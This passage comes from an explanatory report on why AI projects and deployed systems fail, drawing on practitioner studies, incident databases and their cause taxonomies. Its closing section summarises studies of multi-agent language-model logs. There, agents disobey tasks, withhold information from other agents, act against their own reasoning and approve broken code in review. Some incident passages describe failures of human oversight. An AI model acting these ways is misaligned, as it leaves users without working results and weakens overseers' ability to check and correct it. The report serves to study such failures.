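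Teams could avoid many such mistakes by asking questions, but they often don't. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Avoid ML Failures by Asking the Right Questions* describes well-resourced teams that missed a simple piece of business context. It suggests that employees may not ask questions because they try to show competence by appearing to know everything already. Some of Mailach and Siegmund's speakers described the same problem later in projects. Data scientists kept improving a single metric, such as accuracy, without measuring the product's value to users, and the company kept producing proofs of concept that never became products.

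Stanford researchers watched a misunderstanding of this kind develop at a multinational fashion company. Arvind Karunakaran, Luca Vendraminelli and Devesh Narayanan spent from October 2019 to December 2023 among its software developers, according to Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025). They focused on two projects by the same team. One produced a successful tool for distributing products across the supply chain. The other, which failed, was meant to improve "retail productivity", the ratio of a shop's sales to its payroll costs.

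The researchers point to three differences between the projects:

- About ten allocation specialists, who all reported to the same boss, decided where products went, so the developers knew whom to ask. The retail tool involved nearly 200 store managers, who reported to various finance and district managers.
- The specialists saw allocation as a central part of their job and were willing to spend time on a tool for it. Many store managers thought retail productivity had little to do with running a shop well.
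- Allocation was much the same task for every specialist, while each store had its own customers and staffing needs.

This is better evidence than an interview in one respect, because the researchers saw events as they happened rather than relying on people's memories. The successful project also came first, so practice cannot explain why it went better. But the researchers chose these two projects because they were clear examples of success and failure, and all three differences favoured the same project. Two cases cannot show which difference mattered most, or whether any one of them would have been enough to make the retail tool fail.

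The retail tool's objective may also have been faulty, although Stanford HAI does not give this as a reason for the failure. Suppose a shop sells $100,000 of clothes a month and pays $10,000 in wages, so its ratio of sales to wages is 10. If it cuts wages to $8,000 and sales fall to $90,000, the ratio rises to 11.25. But if the shop makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it loses $5,000 in profit to save $2,000 in wages. A tool designed to raise the ratio could have recommended this cut, which would have been a specification failure. The developers never got far enough with the store managers to build a useful tool, but someone who knew only the objective might still have blamed it for the failure.

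### Missing and scattered data

A company can have a lot of data and still lack the data a model needs. One of RAND's examples, again from ITPro, is an online shop that logs which links its customers click but not what else was on the screen. A model that recommends products has to learn why a customer chose one item over others, and the log does not show what the customer turned down. Changing the model cannot recover that information, so the shop has to start a new log and wait for enough data to accumulate.

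In other cases the data exist, but another department holds them. Mailach and Siegmund's speakers said that requests for such data often went unanswered, because supplying them cost the other department money and brought it no benefit. At Twitter, the obstacle was the design of the software. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) describes how information about the same user was split among services that each handled one operation. Some of it existed only in logs that were hard to search, and some was not stored anywhere.

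Paleyes and colleagues reviewed published case studies, surveys of particular industries and "lessons learned" papers, mostly from the preceding five years. They grouped the problems they found by project stage and did no interviews of their own.

| Stage | Some of the problems reported |
|---|---|
| Data management | Finding out what data exist, joining separate sources, labelling |
| Model learning | Cost of computing, limited hardware, models that people cannot interpret |
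| Model verification | Measures that do not reflect the business goal, regulation, rare cases |
| Model deployment | Friction in mixed teams, feedback loops, drift |

A further group of problems, including law, ethics, security and users' trust, can affect any stage.

Firebird, a system that helps the Atlanta Fire Department decide which buildings to inspect first, shows why data management takes longer than people expect. Its developers had to combine 12 datasets, including past fires, business licences and households. They matched the records by address, but formats and sometimes spellings differed between datasets, and correcting them took a lot of time. Labels can be even harder to get. A network connection can carry up to 1.5 million packets of data per second, far too many for people to label by hand. According to studies that Paleyes and colleagues cite, the automatic labelling tools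 can be wrong almost 100% of the time for certain applications. In medicine there may be few images, but only specialists can label them, and several usually need to look at each one.

Paleyes and colleagues left the stage at which people decide what they need out of their review, because they regard it as a challenge in many fields besides machine learning. RAND's most common cause of failure arises at that stage, so its absence from the review is not evidence against RAND. The review also relies on published case studies, and teams are more likely to publish one about a system they got working. Firebird's developers, for example, struggled with addresses and still produced a system. Such a review is therefore much better evidence of which obstacles projects meet than of which ones stop them.

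Paleyes and colleagues mention one survey that asked about failed attempts to deploy AI. The market research firm IDC questioned 2,473 organisations and found that a significant portion of their attempts failed, mainly because of lack of expertise, bias in data and high costs.

### How a working model fails when engineers connect it

Integration can start to fail as soon as data scientists hand over their model. In the companies that Mailach and Siegmund's speakers described, software engineers often used different programming languages and tools from the data scientists, and sometimes had to rewrite the whole model. Somebody then had to check that the new version behaved like the old one, and each update meant rewriting and checking again. One speaker recalled spending weeks in meetings and emails to help a colleague get a model running. Some of RAND's interviewees had seen models that never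 left the test environment because the production environment could not meet the models' requirements.

A model can still create costs after it has been connected successfully. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google explain these costs as technical debt, a software engineering term for the extra maintenance that a team takes on when it chooses a quick solution over a sound one. Machine learning lets a team build a complex prediction system quickly, but Sculley and colleagues argue that the system commonly incurs massive maintenance costs afterwards. The risks they list include entanglement, undeclared consumers and data dependencies.

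#### Entangled inputs

Entanglement means that engineers cannot change one input without affecting how the model should use the others. Suppose that the hospital's ward model from earlier uses two temperature readings, one from a bedside sensor and one typed in by a nurse, and that the two nearly always agree. If *s* and *n* are the degrees above normal in each reading, training might produce the score

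2*s* + 2*n*

A patient whose temperature is 1.5 degrees above normal in both readings scores 6. The hospital then stops asking nurses to type in temperatures, and the software fills the empty field with zero. The same patient now scores 3, even though the sensor reading still contains nearly all the information. A model trained on the sensor alone would have learned 4*s* and given the correct score of 6.

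The team therefore has to retrain and retest the model to remove one input safely. The dependence is easy to see in this formula, but a large model may have hundreds of overlapping inputs, and nobody can tell by looking which ones can substitute for each other.

#### Undeclared users

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's team knowing. The ward model might write its scores to a shared table, where a programmer in another department finds them and feeds them into software that plans intensive care beds. If the model's team later changes the scale from 0–1 to 0–100, the planning software will treat every score above 1 as an emergency. The team's tests will still pass, because the warnings on the ward are as accurate as before.

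A hidden user can also corrupt the model's training data. If the planner reserves beds for patients with high scores, those patients become more likely to move to intensive care. The ward model uses these transfers as its label, so when the team retrains it on the new records, its earlier scores will have helped cause the outcomes that seem to confirm them. Sculley and colleagues list hidden feedback loops as a separate risk.

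#### Features computed differently

A feature is a value that a model receives as input, such as the number of minutes a patient spent with low blood oxygen in the past day. During training, the team usually computes features from stored records, but the production system computes them from live data, often with different code. Engineers call a mismatch between the training and production features training–serving skew.

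Suppose that the ward model calculates a patient's risk as

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4 + 0.05*t*))

where *t* is the time with low oxygen, in minutes. The model raises an alarm when the risk passes 50%, which happens when −4 + 0.05*t* is above zero, or after 80 minutes. But the live system records the time in seconds. A patient with two minutes of low oxygen should have a risk of about 2%, but the model receives the number 120, calculates a risk of 88% and raises the alarm. The threshold has moved from 80 minutes to 80 seconds.

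The nurses would notice that error within hours. A mismatch would be much harder to spot if the team had trained the model on seconds and the live system supplied minutes. The correct formula would then have 0.05/60 instead of 0.05. For a patient with low oxygen all day, the system would enter 1,440, the number of minutes in a day, and the model would give a risk of about 6%. No patient could set off the alarm, so the ward would seem quiet.

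Evaluation before release would miss either mistake, because the test records come from the same stored files as the training records. The software would not report an error either, since 120 is a valid number. The team could find the problem by comparing live inputs with training inputs, which would differ by a factor of about 60. It could prevent the problem by using the same code to compute the feature in training and in production. For this purpose, Mailach and Siegmund's speakers recommended feature stores, central databases that supply the same features to both.

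One of those speakers described a real case with a similar mismatch. A developer's product worked well in training but went wrong as soon as it was live. He later learned by chance that his training data had come from only one of several streams.

### Sorting the causes into the three classes

One way to sort these causes is by the change that would have saved the project. A cause belongs to specification if a different objective would have been enough, with the same data, staff and surroundings. It belongs to robustness if the model would have worked had its live inputs and surroundings matched the ones it was built for. It belongs to assurance if the project needed only someone able to monitor or control the running system. RAND's causes sort as follows.

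| RAND's cause | What would have saved the project | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood problem | The right objective | Specification |
| Lack of data | Other or better records | None |
| Preference for the latest technology | A simpler tool | None |
| Lack of infrastructure | A production environment that suits the model | Robustness, in part |
| Problem too hard for AI | An easier problem | None |

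Three of the five causes do not fit under specification, robustness or assurance. Classifying infrastructure as a robustness problem is also doubtful, because a model that cannot run in production differs from one that runs but gives wrong answers. The seconds-and-minutes error fits robustness better, although the fix is to correct the code, as with any software bug, rather than to make the model handle more varied inputs.

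Four of Mailach and Siegmund's 16 causes fit the specification, robustness or assurance class reasonably well. Two are specification failures: translating a business problem poorly into a machine learning task, which leads teams to optimise the wrong measure, and lacking production metrics, which hides the mistake. Departments cause robustness failures when they change their data without knowing who depends on it. Missing documentation is an assurance problem because it can leave staff unable to find out why a running model goes wrong. The other 12 causes include unclear job titles, a shortage of skilled people and having no one to decide which tools a team should use. Two of the 12, the culture clash between data scientists and engineers and the lack of engineering skills, make handovers difficult. Even if these two were counted under robustness because they cause integration failures, ten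 causes would still not fit any of the three classes well.

Budget problems and changing priorities also fall outside specification, robustness and assurance failures, since a project that runs out of money may have had a sound objective. *AI Apocalypse* quotes one of RAND's interviewees as saying that models often reach users as "50 percent of what they could have been", and attributes this to shifting priorities and unrealistic timelines. RAND recommends that leaders commit each team to one problem for at least a year. *Why AI adoption is failing* (2025), a Project Management Institute commentary in Fortune, also mentions overpromising and underestimated costs.

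Practitioners disagree about what is wrong with the way teams organise their work. Many of RAND's interviewees said that agile development, which divides work into short periods with fixed goals, suits AI projects badly because nobody can predict how long it will take to explore the data. Mailach and Siegmund's speakers complained that data science lacked a standard process such as Scrum, which is itself a form of agile development. Neither complaint concerns a model's behaviour, and both could be true of the same project, because engineers may feel burdened by a rigid schedule while their managers feel the lack of one.

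#### Whether specification should absorb the rest

A wider reading of "specification" would include every failure to work out or communicate what people need. This reading is reasonable because DeepMind's scheme begins with the designer's ideal specification, and a team that never learns what its users want has gone wrong at that point. The pricing team and the retail team at the fashion company both needed better conversations with the business, though only the pricing team ended up with a model that had the wrong objective.

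The wider reading would include a cause RAND lists, the preference for the latest technology, because those teams don't start from what their users need. It would also include four more of Mailach and Siegmund's causes: poor communication between technical and other staff, managers who don't understand machine learning, data scientists who feel no connection to the business goal, and the lack of an organisational strategy. Two of RAND's five causes and eight of Mailach and Siegmund's 16 would remain. Even if the online shop had known exactly what it wanted, it would still have lacked the records it needed, and a clear goal would not help with a task that can't be done.

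The broader definition would mix systems that pursue the wrong goal, which engineers can test and correct, with projects that never produced a system. Nobody could compare the combined count with a count of incidents. It seems better to keep the narrow definition and record unclear requirements as a separate cause of stopped projects.

These tallies also count kinds of cause, not projects. Three of RAND's five causes are not specification, robustness or assurance failures, but those three could account for a tenth of stopped projects or for most of them. Mailach and Siegmund declined to rank their findings by frequency, because readers might confuse how often speakers mention a problem with how serious it is. The talks they list under each heading give only a rough idea of frequency. Of the 73 talks, 34 mention products driven by hype and 27 mention moving models into production.

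Measuring the share of projects that stopped for each cause would require records from individual projects, such as budgets, evaluation results and emails from the week the work stopped. RAND's interviewees and Mailach and Siegmund's speakers were looking back, and neither study checked their accounts against such records. A finance director may remember that the pricing tool was too expensive, a data scientist that nobody mentioned profit, and an engineer that the cost data never arrived. All three accounts can be true of the same project, so the cause a study assigns to it would depend on whom the researchers interviewed.

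## Recorded incidents sorted by cause

Incident records have an advantage over interviews because each describes a particular event, and anyone can read the published reports behind it. In 2021 CSET published its classification of 100 incidents as specification, robustness or assurance failures, which is the most direct test of the three classes on real cases. But the classification was based mainly on news stories, which rarely explain why a system went wrong.

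### How the database collects incidents

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a published report, such as a newspaper article or an academic paper, and editors decide whether it describes an AI incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives their working definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, editors do not have to prove that it occurred or that the system caused it.

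Editors group all reports about one event into a single incident, but it isn't always clear what counts as one event. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk model, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The database lists the scandal as one incident, although each family was harmed separately. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, while one entry from 2024 covers a US safety agency's investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents.

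### What CSET's annotators counted

McGregor (2021) announced CSET's scheme in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, posted on the AI Incident Database's blog on 8 July. A changing group of Georgetown students had filled in the scheme's fields for CSET, covering every incident then in the database. According to the database's page for the scheme, two annotators classify each incident independently, other people review their answers, and a random selection goes through a further check. However, the page attributes this procedure to the scheme's second edition, so the students may have coded the first 100 incidents differently.

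One field records "causative factors within AI system", and annotators could choose more than one.

| Label | Incidents | Share of the 78 not marked unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 45 | 58% |
| Robustness | 35 | 45% |
| Assurance | 16 | 21% |
| Unknown or unclear | 22 | – |

Annotators assigned about 78 of 100 cases to at least one of three classes: specification, robustness and assurance failures. But the published counts include no label for any other cause. An annotator who blamed poorly trained staff, for example, had to pick the nearest class, choose "unknown" or leave the field empty. The count is therefore not enough evidence that these three kinds of failure explain 78% of incidents.

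The specification count is also hard to interpret. In a separate field, annotators marked 72 of the 100 incidents as accidents, meaning that harm arose because a system acted unexpectedly. The database's broad definition of specification, read literally, should cover nearly all of those 72, yet only 45 incidents have that label. The annotators seem to have applied a narrower rule than the written one, and readers cannot tell what it was.

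Each incident counts once, however serious it was. Annotators judged the harm negligible in 46 incidents, and eight incidents involved at least one death. Ranking the causes by deaths or money lost could give a quite different order.

### Incidents with more than one cause

The four counts add up to 118, so some incidents must have more than one label. Suppose that annotators never combined "unknown" with another label and never left the field empty. The 78 remaining incidents then share

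45 + 35 + 16 = 96 labels

One label each accounts for 78 of these and leaves 18 extra. If *d* incidents have two labels and *t* have all three, then

*d* + 2*t* = 18

Between 9 and 18 of the 78 incidents (12% to 23%) have more than one cause. The number is 18 if no incident has three causes, and 9 if every incident with more than one cause has three.

This range depends on both assumptions. Annotators left some fields empty; the entries for level of autonomy, for example, add up to only 91. If the cause field also had nine gaps, the 96 labels would belong to 69 incidents, and between 14 and 27 of those would have more than one cause. But if annotators combined "unknown" with one of the classes 18 times, the classes might not overlap at all.

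Even 27 seems low, because both of Arnold and Toner's hypothetical blackouts fit more than one class. Annotators may have stopped at the first label that fit, or the news stories may have contained too little detail to support another.

### Whether two readers would agree

CSET does not appear to have published how often its annotators agreed on an incident's cause. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much the counts depend on who coded the incidents.

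Even a published percentage would need care, because two annotators often agree by chance. Suppose each marks 45% of incidents as specification failures and 16% as assurance failures, the same shares as in CSET's counts. If they chose incidents at random, they would agree on whether specification applied in

0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of cases

and on whether assurance applied in

0.16² + 0.84² = 73.1% of cases

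Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the annotators agreed 80% of the time on both labels, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.60 for specification, which is fairly good. It would be only 0.26 for assurance, because annotators who rarely use a label agree most of the time by leaving it out.

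Paeth and colleagues report from work on CSET's second edition that better definitions and examples reduced but did not remove the variation between annotators, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They give no figure either.

Disagreement over a few labels could change the ranking. Specification leads robustness by ten incidents, so changing five labels from specification to robustness would produce a tie. The ranking also depends on how the editors divide events into incidents. If one of the 35 robustness incidents had combined 12 similar crashes, listing each crash separately would give robustness 46 incidents and put it ahead of specification.

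### Three cases that readers could code differently

In October 2020, a Scottish football club used an AI-controlled camera to follow the ball. During one match it kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the action. CSET's annotators reviewed this incident, and Hoffmann and Frase (2023) use it in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* to show how people can disagree about whether any harm occurred. People could also disagree about its cause. A bald head that looks like a ball is an unusual input, which suggests a robustness failure. But the camera also didn't do what the club wanted, which is enough for a specification failure under the database's wording. If nobody at the ground could take over the camera, the incident would also fit as an assurance failure.

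The second case is a near miss from 2016, when an Uber car in self-driving mode ran a red light and almost hit another car. It would be a robustness failure if glare hid the signal from the car's sensors, and a specification failure if the software gave too much weight to keeping up speed. If a supervisor in the car had no time to brake, it would also be an assurance failure. A short news report of such an incident could fit all three explanations.

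Two papers attribute the third case to different causes. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to find people who had paid others to take the English tests required for UK visas. The software marked 97% of UK tests as suspicious. Staff then classified 58% of the 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began to cancel visas. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a design failure, because the system was designed with far more emphasis on finding cheats than on protecting innocent people. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) treats it as a failure of human oversight. Two members of staff had to agree before a test was ruled invalid, but staff rejected more than half of the tests the software flagged, even though it had flagged an implausibly large number.

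Design failure roughly corresponds to specification, and human oversight to assurance. Neither analysis is wrong, but the better choice may depend on how accurate the software was. Experts disputed this, and Raji and colleagues report estimates of its error rate from 1% to 30%. Those rates would mean about 340 to 10,200 wrong accusations if they applied to the roughly 33,900 invalid tests. At the lower end, the software mostly worked and the main problem was that innocent people had no good way to clear their names, while at the upper end the software itself was a serious part of the problem.

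### Recording causes as known or potential

Outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident, so *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a scheme for inferring likely causes, called Goals, Methods and Failures. Annotators first record the system's goal, such as translation, which incident reports nearly always reveal. They then check what technology was used in earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. With help from technical experts, they infer the likely technology and, from that, the likely technical causes. They mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they are less sure, and attach the passage that supports it.

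Annotators using Pittaras and McGregor's categories found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident in the first 41 incidents. CSET's coding has about 1.2 labels for each incident with a known cause. Part of the difference is that Pittaras and McGregor's categories are finer, so one robustness failure could involve several of them. But the gap also suggests that a single label leaves out much of what went wrong.

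About 49% of the annotators' labels were "known" and 51% were "potential". The share of known causes was probably lower than 49%, because the total includes the systems' goals. The averages imply about 304 labels, of which 148 were known and 49 described goals. If every goal was known, only 99 of the other 255 labels (39%) were. So even annotators with technical training, including some researchers with PhD-level expertise, had to infer most of what they recorded about technologies and causes.

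The method can also be circular. If annotators gave several early translation incidents the cause "distributional bias", later annotators will see that label when they look up similar cases. They may then infer the same cause for a new incident whose reports contain no technical information. A growing count for that label could partly reflect the first few guesses. Keeping known and potential labels separate helps, because readers can leave the guesses out.

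In a later set of counts on the AI Incident Database, the most common known failure is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. Generalization is a model's ability to handle cases outside its training data, so this label is closest to robustness. "Unsafe exposure or access" has 47 incidents, and "lack of transparency", which is closest to assurance, has 42. CSET's coding put specification first. The two rankings cover different sets of incidents, and Pittaras and McGregor's scheme may divide specification failures among several narrower labels, so the rankings do not directly contradict each other. They show, however, that the leading cause can depend on the classification scheme.

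### Tasks that no system could do

Raji and colleagues used a different collection, the AIAAIC repository, which draws on contributions from journalism professionals. From more than 800 cases, they chose 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which technology said to use AI, machine learning or data failed and caused the reported harm. They tagged the cases, compared and merged their tags, and arrived at four groups of failures.

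| Group | Types of failure | Nearest of the three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually or practically impossible | None |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation, missing safety features | Depends on the type |
| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks, unplanned uses | Mostly robustness |
| Communication failures | False, exaggerated or misleading claims | None |

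A task is conceptually impossible if the data have no plausible connection to what the model should predict. Raji and colleagues give the example of software meant to detect criminality from a person's face. A task is practically impossible if the connection exists but nobody can obtain suitable data. They argue that many predictive policing tools have this problem, because accurate records of when and where crimes happen do not exist and never will. Victims do not report every crime, and police records also depend on where officers patrol.

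Predictive policing uses recorded crime as a proxy for crime, and the proxy is poor. According to Raji and colleagues, nobody could collect the data for a better objective. The failure therefore falls outside the specification class, which covers failures that a better objective would fix, though an annotator with only three classes might still put it there. RAND's interviewees named the same kind of problem, a task too hard for AI, as a cause of stopped projects.

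Communication failures are also difficult to classify. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software, at its default setting, to compare photographs of members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and the software falsely matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence for a match, but Raji and colleagues found that the company had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85% and put the advice to raise them in manuals that users did not read. The same model with a higher threshold would have returned fewer false matches, so police needed accurate information about how to use it more than a different objective or more varied training data.

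Raji and colleagues' types overlap too. They list an Idaho system that set limits on disability assistance under poor implementation, because its makers had to throw out two-thirds of their records, and under missing safety features, because officials who heard appeals felt unable to question its results. Their types show that important causes fall outside specification, robustness and assurance, but their case studies do not establish how common those causes are.

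*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the vocabulary of AI safety in general. It finds that this vocabulary covers a range of real incidents, but that explaining them fully also requires looking at the people and institutions around a system.

### CSET's later schemes

CSET seems to have stopped using the three classes to code incidents. Hoffmann and Frase describe the second edition of its scheme, which focuses on whether harm occurred, what kind, and whether an AI system's behaviour led to it. They list the developer, the sector, and the system's task and level of autonomy, but not specification, robustness or assurance. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes the second edition and Pittaras and McGregor's scheme among those in use, but not the first edition. Hoffmann and Frase do not explain why the cause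 field is missing, though they note that public reports often lack technical details.

Hoffmann and Frase also apply a stricter test for whether AI contributed to the harm. They exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless train in Delhi, which happened because staff had not set the brakes after maintenance. They also exclude a formula that underestimated the risk of kidney disease in Black patients, because it was a fixed equation rather than an AI system. Both events have low ID numbers in the database, so they were probably among the 100 that CSET coded in 2021. If so, the original counts include events that CSET would no longer regard as AI harm.

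#### Six mechanisms

Hoffmann's 2025 brief returns to causes with a new set of categories. She identified six mechanisms from CSET's earlier review of more than 200 incidents:

- Harm by design: the developer built the system to do harm.
- Misuse: a user turned the system to a harmful purpose against the developer's intentions.
- Attacks: someone interfered with the system, for example to get round its safeguards.
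- AI failures: the system made errors, malfunctioned, got worse or gave biased results.
- Failures of human oversight: people did not notice or correct the system's mistakes.
- Integration harm: the system worked as intended but did damage in the setting where people used it.

She then tested the categories on 200 incidents drawn at random from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, or 44.5%. The random draw improves on CSET's earlier, non-random set and allows a meaningful margin of error, about 7 percentage points either way. This margin applies only to incidents in the database, not to AI systems in general.

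AI failures are by far the largest category, but fewer than half of the incidents involved one. In 48 cases, Hoffmann judged that either a developer had designed a system for harm or a user had misused it, but she could not tell which. The categories of specification, robustness and assurance failure were not meant to cover people who use a working system to deceive or abuse others.

The category of AI failures also groups many specification and robustness failures together. One of Hoffmann's examples is an Arkansas algorithm that cut home care for disabled people because of errors in how it handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. This case counts as an AI failure whether the designers specified the wrong rule or a programmer made a mistake. Her results therefore cannot confirm that specification failures outnumber robustness failures.

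#### Integration harm

Integration harm differs from the integration failures that stop projects because the connected model works. Starbucks, for example, introduced software that scheduled shifts according to predicted customer numbers. Workers' schedules changed constantly and at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely. Hoffmann thinks the company probably did not want to cause hardship, but its use of the software put savings ahead of the staff's need for a predictable income.

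An evaluation of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, found that Chicago's police were dispatched about 70 times a day after its introduction, twice as often as before. Officers took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. The system could have done this harm even if it had identified every gunshot correctly.

Both cases could count as specification failures under the database's wording, since Chicago's police presumably did not intend to respond more slowly to emergencies. But a better gunshot detector would not help, because the department would still have to hire more officers or change its rules for sending them out. The Starbucks case is closer to a true specification failure, because the software could have included a penalty for late changes to the schedule.

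### What gets into the database

The mix of incidents has changed since 2021. In CSET's first set, annotators marked only four of 100 incidents as deliberate or expected. Under another AI Incident Database scheme, which uses categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, 416 of 988 incidents (42%) are intentional. The definitions differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the increase is large. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI (2025)* reviews 499 publicly reported incidents and finds that problems with how people used the systems caused most of them.

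Some of this change may come from changes in press coverage rather than in AI. Hoffmann warns that the database over-represents events that attract attention or fit current debates. The press is more likely to report a politician's faked voice than a scheduling program that gives shop workers irregular hours, so integration harm may be more common than the records suggest. Harms that develop slowly, such as students learning less because they rely on chatbots, may never appear as a single event.

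Language also has a large effect. Hoffmann and Frase found that in March 2023 more than 99% of the reports were in English. McGregor points out that employees of the Partnership on AI's member organisations submitted much of the early material, which helps explain why large technology companies appear so often. Google developed the systems in 18 of CSET's first 100 incidents.

These biases can also affect how incidents divide among the three classes. A journalist can see that a recruitment tool favours men, but may need the training data to learn whether the tool had a bad objective or met applicants unlike those it was trained on. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an operator could have stopped a system. Assurance failures may therefore account for more incidents than the 16 in CSET's count.

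Better access would not always establish the cause. Paeth and colleagues note that logs may be missing or incomplete, and that even developers may not know how a customer had modified a system. Saying that an AI system caused a harm also implies that the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. In Arkansas, neither the agency nor the software's supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program.

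The most important bias for studying stopped projects is towards systems in use. Hoffmann and Frase say the database probably under-represents incidents before deployment, because developers rarely publish information about how they build their systems.

### Whether a rough classification is good enough

McGregor wrote in 2021 that reasonable people could classify the same incident differently, and gave this as the reason for hosting more than one classification scheme. Hoffmann acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once and that their boundaries are often unclear, but argues that the categories are still useful because they call for different remedies from different people. For instance, security measures may prevent misuse but do nothing about integration harm. Paeth and colleagues add that uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

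This is a good defence of using the categories as a checklist. In the English test case, someone who suspected a specification failure would have asked ETS to give more weight to protecting innocent people. Someone who suspected a robustness failure would have asked for tests on new recordings with different accents and background noise. Someone who suspected an assurance failure would have asked for an independent review once the software had marked 97% of tests as suspicious. ETS could have done all three without deciding which class the failure belonged to.

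The defence is weaker when someone uses the counts to decide where to spend money, because changing a few labels could change which class ranks first. A rough label can also lead to the wrong remedy. If predictive policing counts as a specification failure, a police department may spend years looking for a better measure of crime, although Raji and colleagues argue that the necessary data will never exist.

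## Failure labels on the logs of language-model agents

Language-model agents use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The software around an agent can log every message, tool call and result, so someone who wants to know why an agent failed can read what it did. This is rarely possible for the events in an incident database. Researchers have labelled thousands of these logs since 2025, and their work gives some idea of how well anyone can identify the cause of a failure with an almost complete record of what happened.

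### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied systems in which several agents share a task. In ChatDev, for example, agents play the chief executive, programmer and tester of a software company. The researchers collected 1,642 logs from seven systems that worked on programming, mathematics and general questions. The agents ran on models from 2023 to early 2025, mainly versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3, with some open models.

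Cemri and colleagues derived their failure labels from the logs rather than from a preset list of causes. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers read the material, name what they find, and keep comparing and regrouping the names until new material adds nothing. Expert annotators did this with about 150 logs and identified 14 failure modes. To test the definitions, annotators independently labelled small batches of logs, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is very high.

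That figure comes from only 15 logs, or 210 yes-or-no decisions per annotator if each considered all 14 modes in every log. The annotators had also helped to refine the definitions, and people who had not might agree less.

OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, labeled most of the 1,642 logs using the annotators' definitions, and its kappa against human labels was 0.77. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that evaluations of agents disclose too little about the reliability of model-based judges like this one. Cemri and colleagues did publish their kappa, but it does not show which failure modes o1 assigns too often or too rarely. If o1 assigns one mode too often, that mode's share will be too high across the whole collection.

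| Group | Failure modes and their share of all labels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) | 32% |
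| Task verification | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 24% |

One log can have several labels, and the shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels, not of logs. A label records only that something went wrong, not that it caused the agent to fail. An agent that repeats a step may waste a minute and then fail for a different reason.

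The grouping changed between versions. An earlier workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, listed 18 failure modes in four groups, based on five systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% from an intermediate version, which called the largest group "specification issues" instead of system design.

### How far the groups match the three classes

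Specification failures were the most common problem in CSET's count, but the contents of this group do not show that the same is true here, despite the group's old name. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, the user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", and got one that required pairs of coordinates. The objective was right but the agents did not follow it, so this is hardly a specification failure on Arnold and Toner's narrow definition, which requires a wrong objective. Repeating steps and losing the conversation history have even less to do with the objective.

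The best candidate for a specification failure in the group is not knowing when to stop, which accounts for 12.4% of labels, since a designer may have left the stopping rule out of the instructions. Some cases of disobeying the task may also be specification failures, if the instructions were ambiguous. The broader definitions, read literally, would cover nearly all 14 modes.

Verification failures are closer to assurance failures, but most of the checkers in these logs are other agents rather than people. A chess program from ChatDev passed its review because the code compiled, but it broke when someone tried to play by the rules. A person playing the game would have noticed within a few moves. This becomes an assurance failure only if the person relies on the agents' review and has no practical way to check the program.

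Misalignment between agents has no clear counterpart among the three classes. In another log, an agent operating a phone app had information about the username format the app required but did not pass it to the supervising agent. The supervisor did not request it, and the two kept trying to log in until the task failed. A different objective would not have helped, and the app had not changed. This looks more like the poor communication between departments that Mailach and Siegmund's speakers described. However, the most common failure mode in the group, in which an agent's actions contradict its own reasoning, can occur with only one agent. Without that mode, the group would account for 19% of labels instead of 32%.

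Even these modes may not carry over to other agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. It finds that some of their failure modes have no equivalent among Cemri and colleagues'. Some of Cemri and colleagues' modes, such as losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps, also depend on a shared process, so they do not arise in the same form when each agent holds its own context.

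### Repairing the design

A label is more convincing if correcting the labelled fault makes the task succeed. Cemri and colleagues tried this with two systems and left the language model unchanged, so any gain had to come from changes to the systems' design.

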